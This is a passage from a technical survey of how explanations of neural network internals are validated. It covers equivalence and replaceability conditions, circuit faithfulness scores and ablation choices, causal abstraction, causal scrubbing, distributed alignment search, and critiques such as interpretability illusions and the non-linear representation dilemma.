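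The explanation has three stages. The first layer parses the formula by using attention to gather both halves of each clause at the position of its second variable, which then represents the whole clause. The second layer tests the formula against assignments of true and false to the five variables, of which 32 are possible. Only 34 of the 512 neurons in its MLP have much effect on the answer, and each responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. For example, neuron 10 responds when setting $x_0$ to true and the other variables to false satisfies the formula. Finally, the output layer acts as a logical OR, since one strongly active neuron is enough for the answer "s".

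For the middle stage they wrote two versions. One describes each neuron with a small decision tree, which can include exceptions ("this assignment works and that one doesn't"). The other only lists assignments joined by "or". The tree version gave these values of $\varepsilon$:

| Condition | Parse clauses | Try assignments | Combine with OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.0000374 | 0.182 | 0.0128 |
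| Component equivalence | 0.0000374 | 0.182 | 0.00433 |
| Prefix replaceability | 0.0418 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Component replaceability | 0.0418 | 0.0128 | 0.00433 |

All four conditions must hold at every stage, so the explanation as a whole is accurate only to the worst figure, 0.182. The parser recovered the right clauses for every test formula, yet replacing the network's first layer with the parser changed about 4% of the answers. The replacement uses an average activation for each clause and loses whatever else the first layer passes on.

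The simpler "or" lists describe the neurons less accurately than the trees do, with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.309 instead of 0.182. But replacing the first two stages of the network with the lists gave an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.0029, compared with 0.0128 for the trees. An analyst who checked only the final answers would therefore have preferred the less accurate description of the neurons.

Some of these figures depend heavily on the analyst's choices. The parser's near-perfect score depends on treating "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "$x_1$ or $x_0$" as the same clause. If the order has to match, $\varepsilon$ rises to 0.849. This choice is easy to defend because the order makes no logical difference and little difference to the second layer. Palumbo and colleagues' choice of activation values is harder to defend. They counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but set it to 2 when translating symbols back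 into activations. Without this amplification, $\varepsilon$ for replacing the first two stages rose from 0.0128 to 0.249.

They also deliberately damaged the explanation by making its parser replace 1% of clauses with random ones, so about one formula in ten contained a mistake. The component tests of the later stages gave the same figures, because those stages still received their input from the network. The prefix tests detected the damage, with prefix equivalence rising from 0.182 to 0.212 at the middle stage and from 0.0128 to 0.0315 at the last. The figures for the last stage are smaller because the OR often gives the right answer even when some of its inputs are wrong.

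### A transformer that adds on a clock

The other case study tests an existing explanation. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 = 7.

The network they studied turns numbers into rotations. Picture the numbers from 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a circle, so that $a$ corresponds to $a/113$ of a full turn. To add $b$, turn further by $b/113$. Going past a full turn subtracts 113 automatically. The network does this on five circles at once, and on circle $k$ each step of one covers $k/113$ of a turn, where $k$ is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. With $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, the embedding supplies the sine and cosine of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$. The attention heads and the first half of the MLP then combine them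 using the school formulas for the sum of two angles:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) - \sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$$

$$\sin(w_k(a+b)) = \sin(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) + \cos(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$$

The rest of the network scores every possible answer $c$ by summing $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the five circles, and outputs the $c$ with the highest total. For the right answer each cosine is 1, so the total is 5. On any one circle the runner-up scores 0.998, but the runner-up is a different number on each circle, so the total separates the right answer more clearly than a single circle does.

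Nanda and colleagues supported this account by examining activations and weights and by ablating particular frequencies. Palumbo and colleagues say that this evidence resembles the two component conditions and that nobody had checked the prefix conditions. They checked all four conditions using linear mappings learned from data and got an $\varepsilon$ of 0.000335, which corresponds to no failures on the test set.

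This result is weaker than it looks because it depends on a loose definition of equality. Sines and cosines are continuous, and a network never reproduces them exactly, so the analyst has to decide when two values count as equal. For the middle stage, Palumbo and colleagues treated two states as equal if they had the same effect on the final answer, both in the network and in the explanation. When they rounded to one decimal place instead, $\varepsilon$ was 1, so the match failed on every input. The network's internal values are therefore close enough to give the right answers, but they don't match the explanation's sines and cosines even to one decimal place. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their looser definition limits how far the equivalence conditions can validate internal behaviour.

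### Copies, free mappings and redundancy

An exact copy of the network would meet all four conditions, with mappings that leave everything unchanged. Only the requirement that the explanation be a human-readable program excludes the copy. Palumbo and colleagues do not try to formalise readability, which they regard as subjective and specific to each field. Meeting the conditions can therefore show that an explanation matches the network, but not that it helps anyone understand the network.

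A mapping can also perform computation that the explanation should describe. Suppose a network computes $1/x$ as an intermediate step, while the explanation claims that it stores $x$. If the analyst may choose any mapping, they can choose one that takes the reciprocal, and the explanation will match the network perfectly. Interchange tests of the mapping don't expose the mistake either. Allowing only linear mappings exposes it, because a straight line meets the curve $1/x$ in at most two points. But this restriction is an assumption about how networks store information, and the conditions cannot justify it.

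The estimates of $\varepsilon$ also apply only to the distribution that supplied the test inputs. A small $\varepsilon$ on random formulas with ten clauses doesn't guarantee a small $\varepsilon$ on formulas chosen to be difficult. Even within the distribution, a small $\varepsilon$ allows failures, so a claim about all inputs needs a proof.

Replacing one component at a time can miss errors in an explanation when the network has parallel branches. If two heads compute the same thing and the explanation is wrong about both, replacing either one may change nothing, because the other still supplies the right information. Palumbo and colleagues drafted an additional axiom that covers replacing any combination of components at once, but the number of combinations grows so fast that nobody can check the axiom efficiently in its present form. The IOI circuit would need this axiom because its backup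 heads take over when the name movers fail.

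## Faithfulness to the model's outputs

An explanation has output faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, within the stated tolerance, over its whole input domain. Researchers usually test a circuit for this by ablating the rest of the model and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. When Wang and colleagues did this for IOI, the 26 heads kept 87% of the model's logit difference, but reasonable changes to the test can push the figure above 100% or below zero.

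### Faithful and plausible explanations

The word "faithful" comes from earlier research on explaining language models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. They imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

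Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings, since people can judge only whether an explanation sounds right. They also argue that the tests should not use the correct answers, because a faithful explanation should account for the model's mistakes too.

If an explanation can make predictions itself, as a list of rules can, researchers can test its faithfulness by counting how often it agrees with the model. If an explanation only marks the important words, they can delete those words and see whether the prediction changes (comprehensiveness), or keep only those words and see whether the prediction stays the same (sufficiency). Researchers can test a circuit for sufficiency in a similar way, by keeping its components and ablating the model's other components.

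Comparing an explanation's predictions with the model's outputs can more easily refute the explanation than confirm it. If they differ, the explanation is wrong somewhere. Matching outputs are weaker evidence, because two programs can sort a list by different methods and always return the same result. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail on some inputs because it simplifies the model, so they would measure faithfulness by degree.

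### The circuit test and its formula

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe a common version of the test. Each input has a corrupted partner that calls for a different answer. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with a plural verb such as "are", and its partner, "The key on the cabinet", with "is". The analyst runs the model on the first sentence, but every edge outside the circuit carries the value from the second. The input to a component $v$ is then

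$$\sum_u \left( i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \right)$$

where $z_u$ is the output of an earlier component $u$ in this run, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted sentence, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not.

The score compares the chosen measure for the circuit ($m$), the whole model ($b$), and the baseline ($b'$), in which the analyst ablates everything.

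$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

A circuit that does no better than the baseline scores 0, and one that matches the model scores 1. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4, the baseline's is 1 and the circuit's is 3.4. The circuit's score is (3.4 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.8. Wang and colleagues did not subtract a baseline. They got their 87% by dividing the circuit's logit difference, 3.10, by the model's, 3.56. The circuit in the example would score 0.85 by that method.

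The baseline depends on the corrupted sentences. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely, so the baseline is near zero. Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, swaps the two names instead. GPT-2 small then favours the other name, and the average logit difference goes from 3.36 to −3.53. A useless circuit that gives both names equal logits ($m = 0$) would score 0 with a baseline of zero, but 3.53/6.89, or 51%, with swapped names.

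### Why a score of 1 is weak evidence

The formula's faithfulness score has no upper limit. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) studies sentences that mislead readers about their structure. Most readers expect a comma after "After the politician signed the bill", but the sentence could continue with "was". In Pythia-70m, a very small language model, a circuit of 65 sparse autoencoder features for such sentences scored 3.48. A circuit for another type of misleading sentence scored 0.20. Hanna and Mueller think the first circuit probably lacked many of the features that make the continuation it promotes less likely. As they added more features, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1.

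A circuit can also get a perfect score by omitting parts of the model that affect the output. Suppose some heads add 4 to a logit difference and others subtract 1, for a total of 3. A circuit with three quarters of the helpful effect and none of the harmful effect also totals 3, so with a baseline of zero it scores exactly 1. Something similar may have happened with IOI, where Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit without the negative and backup name mover heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's differed by 0.46, even though they had good evidence that the negative heads affect the output.

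Averaging faithfulness scores over many inputs also hides errors on individual ones. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) scored the IOI circuit on individual sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model fairly well on average but not on many individual sentences.

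The extreme values come from dividing by small numbers. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, the circuit's are 3 and 1, and the baseline is zero. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 0.98. Scoring each sentence separately gives 0.75 and 10, which average about 5.4. The first method makes the circuit look nearly perfect, even though it is well off on both sentences. Arora and colleagues divide averages, while Hanna and Mueller average the separate scores. Since Hanna and Mueller had only 24 sentences of each type, a few small denominators could have contributed to their score of 3.48.

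Comparing circuits with random sets of edges helps a little. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same size, and every circuit did better than all 100. This shows that the choice of edges matters, but not that the circuits are right. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a circuit that matched the model on every input might not be what the intact model relies on, because other components may be able to do the same job.

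### Choices that move the score

After Zhang and Nanda compared some ways of running such tests, Miller and colleagues studied a larger set of variations. They list six choices: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, which replacement values to use, which token positions to ablate, whether to remove the original signal or restore it in a corrupted run, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

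They then retested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had used averages to ablate nodes at particular token positions.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Use values from single sentences instead of averages | Lower, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
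| Use more sentences to compute the averages | Higher |
| Test only sentences that name the subject first ("When John and Mary") | Higher than for the opposite order |
| Average the separate scores instead of dividing averages | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so a test that ablates edges at those positions fits the claim best. Yet this test gave a median score well over 100%. Node ablation gave a lower score, though one might expect a higher one because it leaves every connection between the kept heads in place, including those outside the circuit.

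Two other published circuits were also sensitive to how activations were replaced. One recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When Miller and colleagues replaced every activation in the model with an average, its accuracy was about 33%, the rate expected from guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because the replacement values corresponded to a wrong answer. The circuit therefore has to supply missing information in both tests, but in the second it also has to overcome false information.

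Miller and colleagues found the clearest case of a circuit depending on the ablation method in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. The transformer reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge belongs in the circuit under that method, but it can be left out when ablation uses values from another input, because those preserve the positions. Conmy and colleagues had earlier judged three search algorithms against the circuit that zero ablation requires, although the algorithms used or approximated replacement values from other inputs. All three seemed to fail. Once Miller and colleagues adapted the algorithms to work on edges and used the same kind of ablation to define the reference circuit, all three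 recovered it perfectly.

Even with complete knowledge of the program, the correct circuit depends on which ablation the analyst chooses. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. With zero ablation, the circuit also has to determine that a name should come next. Both behaviors are reasonable to explain, but a faithfulness score for one does not support a claim about the other.

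The measure of behaviour also matters. A logit difference covers only two words. A common alternative, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, covers the whole vocabulary:

$$\sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's probability for token $t$ and $q(t)$ is the circuit's. The divergence is never negative, so errors on different inputs cannot cancel. But if a circuit's task is to choose between two names, the divergence also penalizes its errors on unrelated words. Rai and colleagues generally recommend the logit difference for locating components because it excludes effects that raise both answers' logits equally.

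### Activations the model never meets

The ablation itself can also cause a low score. If the replacement values are unlike any that occurred in training, later components may malfunction, and the analyst may wrongly attribute the low score to the circuit.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of damage that ablating a component can cause. Deletion removes information that the model needs, while spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or leave it with contradictory signals. A test of a component's importance should measure only deletion.

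This objection applies most strongly to zero ablation. Replacing an activation with its average is usually safer, but the average can also be a value that the component never produces. Rai and colleagues give the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose average is the centre.

One response is to replace a component's value with its value on another input, since the component does produce that value. This solves the problem for each component separately, but a value from one sentence can still contradict the values that the circuit computes from another. Choosing a very similar sentence reduces such conflicts, but Li and Janson note that the replacement then contains some information about the original input, so the deletion is incomplete. Suitable sentence pairs are also hard to construct for more general behaviours.

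Li and Janson propose replacing a component's activation with whichever constant does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\, M(X)\big)$$

Here $M_A(X,a)$ is the model's output on input $X$ when component $A$ has the fixed value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the disagreement with the unaltered model. No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant, because a random replacement's average loss is an average of the losses from individual constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. The best constant contains no information about the input either, so any extra damage from zeros, averages or randomly drawn values must be spoofing.

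By this standard, most of the damage in ordinary ablation experiments comes from spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, replacing the component's output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using the average, and 17.7% as much as using a value from a random input. Li and Janson acknowledge that even the best constant may cause slight spoofing. When the method is used to score a whole circuit, the analyst also chooses the constants outside the circuit to suit it, so the score measures what the circuit can do under favourable conditions rather than how it performs among the model's usual activations.

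Hanna and Mueller defend zero ablation for sparse autoencoder features. These features are mostly inactive, and each becomes active only when some part of the activation differs from its average. Setting a feature to zero is therefore closer to restoring an average than to inserting an arbitrary value.

### Later confirmations and repairs

Recent evidence suggests that mean ablation and values from corrupted inputs can give very different results, at least for small circuits, although Hanna and colleagues expected the results to be much the same. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) evaluates circuits with values from corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation, its circuits for completing the documentation of a computer function had an accuracy of 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in a third. Circuits that still performed well when the method changed generally contained most of the model's edges. This is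 a problem for short explanations, because testing a smaller circuit means ablating more of the model.

Some findings hold when the ablation method changes. Li and Subramani (2026) found in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that disabling the heads and MLPs in one task's circuit harmed that task about as much as disabling another task's circuit did. They used zero ablation, then repeated the experiments with averages in place of zeros and reached the same conclusions. Their result may be more robust than a single score because it compares two interventions of the same type.

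Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, tackle overshoot. They noticed that researchers use "faithfulness" both for how well a circuit performs and for how closely it matches the model, and they give each meaning its own measure. If $f(C_k)$ is the score of a circuit that contains a share $k$ of the model's edges, then

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

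CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards high scores. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, penalises any departure from 1, the score at which a circuit matches the model. Suppose a method's circuits score 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half. Their CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect match, but their CMD is 0.5 instead of 0. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show this happening in practice with a recent method whose IOI circuits score higher than the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) favours CMD for explaining a whole algorithm, including parts that harm performance.

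The benchmark also fixes a corrupted partner for every input, which makes scores comparable across methods. This doesn't establish that the partners are well chosen, and Mueller and colleagues accept that the partner largely defines the task. CMD doesn't solve the averaging problem either. If an analyst averages over sentences before computing $f$, a circuit that is too strong on half of them and too weak on the rest can still get a perfect score. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

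### From a circuit to a description

The circuit test uses only a list of components, so its score doesn't depend on how an analyst describes what they do. The 26 IOI heads would still score 87% if an analyst said that they work out from the grammar who receives the drink. That description is wrong, or at least badly incomplete, because adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" makes GPT-2 small choose the wrong name far more often, even though it doesn't change who receives the drink.

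Mahale tried to measure the gap between circuits and descriptions. The study used 50 IOI prompts and picked six heads whose separately measured effects added up to 61.4% of the logit difference between original and swapped prompts. A language model then wrote short explanations from data about these heads. One explanation was that GPT-2 predicts "Mary" because one name mover head gives "Mary" 66.5% of its attention and "John" only 7.0%. It left out why the head prefers "Mary", which is the part of the circuit that most needs explaining.

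The heads cited in the explanations scored 100% for sufficiency but only 22% for comprehensiveness, meaning that ablating them removed 22% of the logit difference. Mahale concludes that the heads are sufficient and that backup mechanisms make them unnecessary, but the evidence for this is thin. The sufficiency score is the sum of the cited heads' contributions, whereas the circuit test would run those heads with everything else ablated. The score was also exactly 100% on every prompt, which suggests that the calculation caps it. Ablating six random heads removed more of the logit difference (28.8%) than ablating the cited ones.

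The mismatch varied between prompts. On 34% of them, ablating the cited heads removed less than 15% of the logit difference. Mahale found three patterns among these failures: many heads each contributed a little, an important head was missing from the fixed list, or extra heads were active without contributing. One head outside the list appeared in 82% of the failures, but adding it slightly lowered the combined score. The model's confidence did not help predict failures, as its correlation with comprehensiveness was 0.009.

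Mahale also rated the explanations for quality. Those written by the language model scored 99%, compared with 60% for sentences made from a fixed template. An explanation earns equal credit for naming specific heads, quoting attention percentages, stating the prediction, and mentioning each of the two names. The rating does not measure whether the explanation is true, so a false one with the right names and numbers could get full marks.

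## Faithfulness to the model's internal steps

Suppose one program adds three numbers by computing $(a+b)+c$ and another by computing $a+(b+c)$. Their outputs always match, so comparing outputs can't distinguish them, but an interchange intervention can. If we run the first program on (1, 2, 3) but replace its intermediate sum with the one it computes on (10, 20, 30), that sum becomes 30 and the program outputs 30 + 3 = 33. In the second program, the same swap makes the intermediate sum 50, and the output is 1 + 50 = 51.

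Suppose a neural network has learned to add three numbers, and an analyst thinks that one neuron holds $a+b$. To test this, the analyst runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but gives that neuron the value it has when the input is (10, 20, 30). If the analyst is right, the network should output 33. If it outputs 51 instead, the neuron behaves like $b+c$, and if the output stays at 6, changing the neuron has no effect. The analyst has to choose the inputs with care, because with (4, 5, 6) as the second input, the output would be 12 whether the neuron holds $a+b$ or $b+c$.

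An explanation has causal alignment if its intermediate steps respond to interventions as the model's internal states do.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a general definition of this kind of match. It involves a network $\mathcal{L}$, a simpler algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ and a mapping between them. One part of the mapping, $\tau$, translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The other part, $\omega$, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention $i$,

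$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

The analyst can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result (left), or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm (right). Both must give the same answer.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. In a small network built by hand for inputs of 0 and 1, two neurons compute $\max(0, x_1-x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2-x_1)$. Both are 0 if the first pair matches, and otherwise one of them is 1. The mapping therefore translates equal values of these two neurons as "the first pair matches".

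On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), only the second pair matches, so the answer is "no". If the analyst replaces the values of the first two neurons with their values on an input whose first pair matches, the network's answer becomes "yes". Setting "the first pair matches" to true in the algorithm has the same effect.

In this network, each variable has its own neurons. Trained networks rarely separate variables this way, so researchers often let the mapping rotate a layer's activations before assigning them to variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that many published versions of causal abstraction are special cases of one definition. Deciding which mappings to allow is a harder problem.

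Real networks seldom satisfy the definition perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For $N$ pairs of a base input $b$, which the network runs on, and a source input $s$, which supplies the swapped value,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathcal{L}(b_n \leftarrow s_n) = \mathcal{H}(b_n \leftarrow s_n)\,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the network and the algorithm give the same final answer after the swap, and 0 otherwise. Unlike the replacement conditions of Palumbo and colleagues, this test uses only activations that the network produces. However, it checks intermediate steps only through their effect on the answer, and guessing would score 50% on a balanced yes-or-no task.

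### Causal scrubbing

An analyst can also test an explanation by swapping activations in ways that should not affect the model's behaviour if the explanation is correct. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats an explanation as a claim about which activations can be swapped in this way.

The analyst first writes the explanation as a graph and states which part of the model corresponds to each node. A program then works backwards from the output. For each part of the model, it randomly picks another input that, according to the explanation, should give that part the same value, and uses the activation from that input. If a part is irrelevant under the explanation, the program can pick any input. One run can therefore combine activations from many inputs. The analyst then measures how much of the model's average performance remains.

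Suppose the claim is that the network computes $a+b+c$ by adding $a$ and $b$ first. On (1, 2, 3), the intermediate sum should be 3, so the program may replace the activation with the one from (0, 3, 8), where $a+b$ is also 3. If the claim is right, the output stays at 6. If the activation held $b+c$ instead, its new value would be 11 and the output would be 12.

Redwood Research used the method to refine its account of how a small language model performs induction, which means continuing a sequence that has already appeared in the text. But a vague explanation can pass easily. For example, one in which every part of the model depends on every detail of the input permits no exchanges between different inputs, so the test changes nothing. A good score is therefore stronger evidence when the explanation permits many exchanges.

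### Distributed alignment search

Both tests require the analyst to say in advance where the network stores each variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that an analyst who tests the wrong locations can miss existing structure. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the location instead.

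The analyst chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions $k$. The search starts with an arbitrary rotation of that layer's activations. It runs the network on a base input and a source input, rotates both activations, replaces $k$ coordinates of the base's activation with the source's, rotates the result back, and completes the network's run. It then compares the network's output with the algorithm's output when the chosen variable takes its value from the source input, and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the difference. The network's weights stay fixed. After many repetitions, the analyst measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new input pairs.

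With one dimension, the search amounts to finding a direction $v$ of length 1. The patched activation is

$$h' = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source.

The original experiments found perfect alignments for two relations, equality and entailment between words (as "puppy" entails "dog"). Closer study showed that the entailment representation could be broken down into representations of the individual words, while the equality representation could not. So even a perfect alignment was not enough to determine what the network was representing.

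Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, used DAS to search GPT-2 small for a single direction that records which name came first in the IOI task. They found one with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after the ninth layer. Directions in individual heads of that layer scored 0%, and the two heads that Wang and colleagues had linked to the position signal together scored less than 20%. IIA measures only whether the answer changes, so a head that shifts the logits without changing the answer can score zero. Still, the result suggests that the signal is spread over more heads than the published circuit implies.

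A later version of DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions to swap. Researchers still use the method. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes a high IIA to mean that the model faithfully implements the proposed algorithm, but critics dispute that inference.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that DAS can create a variable that the network doesn't normally use. Patching along a direction changes the output only if the base and source differ in that direction and later layers respond to it. A direction that the network normally uses can meet both conditions, but so can a combination of two unrelated directions.

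Let $d$ be a direction in which the two inputs differ but which later layers ignore. Let $m$ be a dormant direction, at right angles to $d$, in which the inputs do not differ but which could steer the output. DAS may find $v = (d+m)/\sqrt{2}$. If the inputs differ by $\Delta$ along $d$, patching along $v$ adds

$$\frac{\Delta}{2}(d+m)$$

to the activation. The $d$ part has no effect, but the $m$ part steers the output. The information comes from a direction that normally has no influence, and it acts through one that normally carries no information.

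Makelov and colleagues give a toy example with three neurons. On input $x$, the neurons have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so the network copies its input through the third neuron. Patching along the combined direction of the first two neurons, from a source input of 5 into a base input of 1, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching a correct location for $x$ would give the same output, but neither of the first two neurons normally affects the output.

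MLP activations have many dimensions available for such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 output dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on its output. For the IOI task, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one MLP that seemed to encode the names' positions, even though that MLP contributes very little to the circuit. They also found a direction in the residual stream that further experiments supported, so they do not reject DAS altogether.

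Wu and colleagues, some of whom helped develop DAS, reply that the evidence for illusions in real models is weak. The MLP direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference, but its IIA was only 4.2%. They consider this result a failure to find anything. A patch that lowers the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% removes about half the logit difference without changing the answer. They also criticise Makelov and colleagues for training and testing each direction on the same pair of facts in an experiment on factual recall.

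Wu and colleagues also object more generally to the test for illusions. The test removes the part of a direction that has no effect on later layers, then patches along the remainder. If most of the effect disappears, the direction counts as illusory. They apply this test to the third neuron in the toy network, which does carry the signal. Patching the neuron gives 5, but patching along the remainder gives 1.8, so the test wrongly classifies the neuron as illusory.

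This counterexample is weaker than it looks because the remainder is shorter than the original direction. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remainder to length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to widen the gap, but in this network rescaling closes it, and the output is again 5. They are still right that a genuine variable may lie partly in directions that later layers ignore, since a network's activations need not avoid those directions.

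Makelov and colleagues concede that a network could represent a variable in two places whose effects normally cancel, but they find it implausible that this happens in so many MLP layers. One way to investigate is to check whether the patched activation could occur naturally. In the toy network, the activation (3, 2, 1) could never occur, because the first and third neurons are always equal. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) similarly distinguishes harmless departures from natural activations from "pernicious" ones that activate hidden pathways.

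### The non-linear representation dilemma

DAS originally allowed only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens without such a limit. They prove that if the mapping can be any reversible function, however complicated, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
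2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information.
3. At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

None of these is far-fetched. For example, a transformer with random weights provably satisfies the second with probability 1 if its arithmetic is exact.

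The adding network roughly shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the network adds $b$ and $c$ first, but its activation still identifies the whole input. A complicated enough mapping can recover the input (1, 2, 3) from the activation, calculate $a+b$ and return the result as the network's intermediate sum. When the analyst changes this sum to 30, the mapping can supply an activation that makes the network output 33, so the explanation passes because the mapping does the calculation.

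Sutter and colleagues tested whether such mappings can be learned in practice by using DAS with a reversible neural network in place of the rotation. They ran it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using IOI sentences. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. With the more complicated mappings, IIA reached 100% even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these models, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

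However, a mapping learned on one set of names failed on new names. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, and a mapping that works for the names it was trained on may have memorised how to handle them.

### Which mappings to allow

One remedy is to allow only linear mappings. Sutter and colleagues find this restriction intuitively appealing but cannot justify it formally. In the largest Pythia model, IIA with a linear mapping rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, which seems more sensible than a perfect score before training. However, IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the linear mapping may also have learned part of the task. The restriction could also cause researchers to miss real structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear form, although in 2025 they knew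 of no non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

Researchers could also weigh accuracy against the mapping's complexity. They had the same debate over probes, since a powerful probe can learn a property that the model doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues say researchers never resolved that debate, and they recommend deciding case by case.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion for a minimal notion of implementation, under which a network implements an algorithm if a mapping lets an analyst control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they do not think every such claim is a good explanation. Researchers usually want to know what a model will do on inputs they have not tried, and a mapping unrelated to how the network works is unlikely to help. For example, an algorithm for deciding whether a price lies between two numbers should still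 apply when the currency changes from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

This is the most principled of the proposed limits because it follows from the purpose of an explanation rather than a guess about how networks store information. It also explains why the failure on new names counts against the IOI mappings. But it does not specify in advance which mappings are acceptable, and Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restrictions to differ between systems and tasks.

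### Parasite features

Linear mappings also have problems. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove that an invertible linear mapping can join two causally unrelated directions under three assumptions. One direction must separate the inputs into two groups, the other must steer the output, and the groups must be compact and far apart enough for the mapping to turn the difference between them into a sufficiently large push. They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter assumptions.

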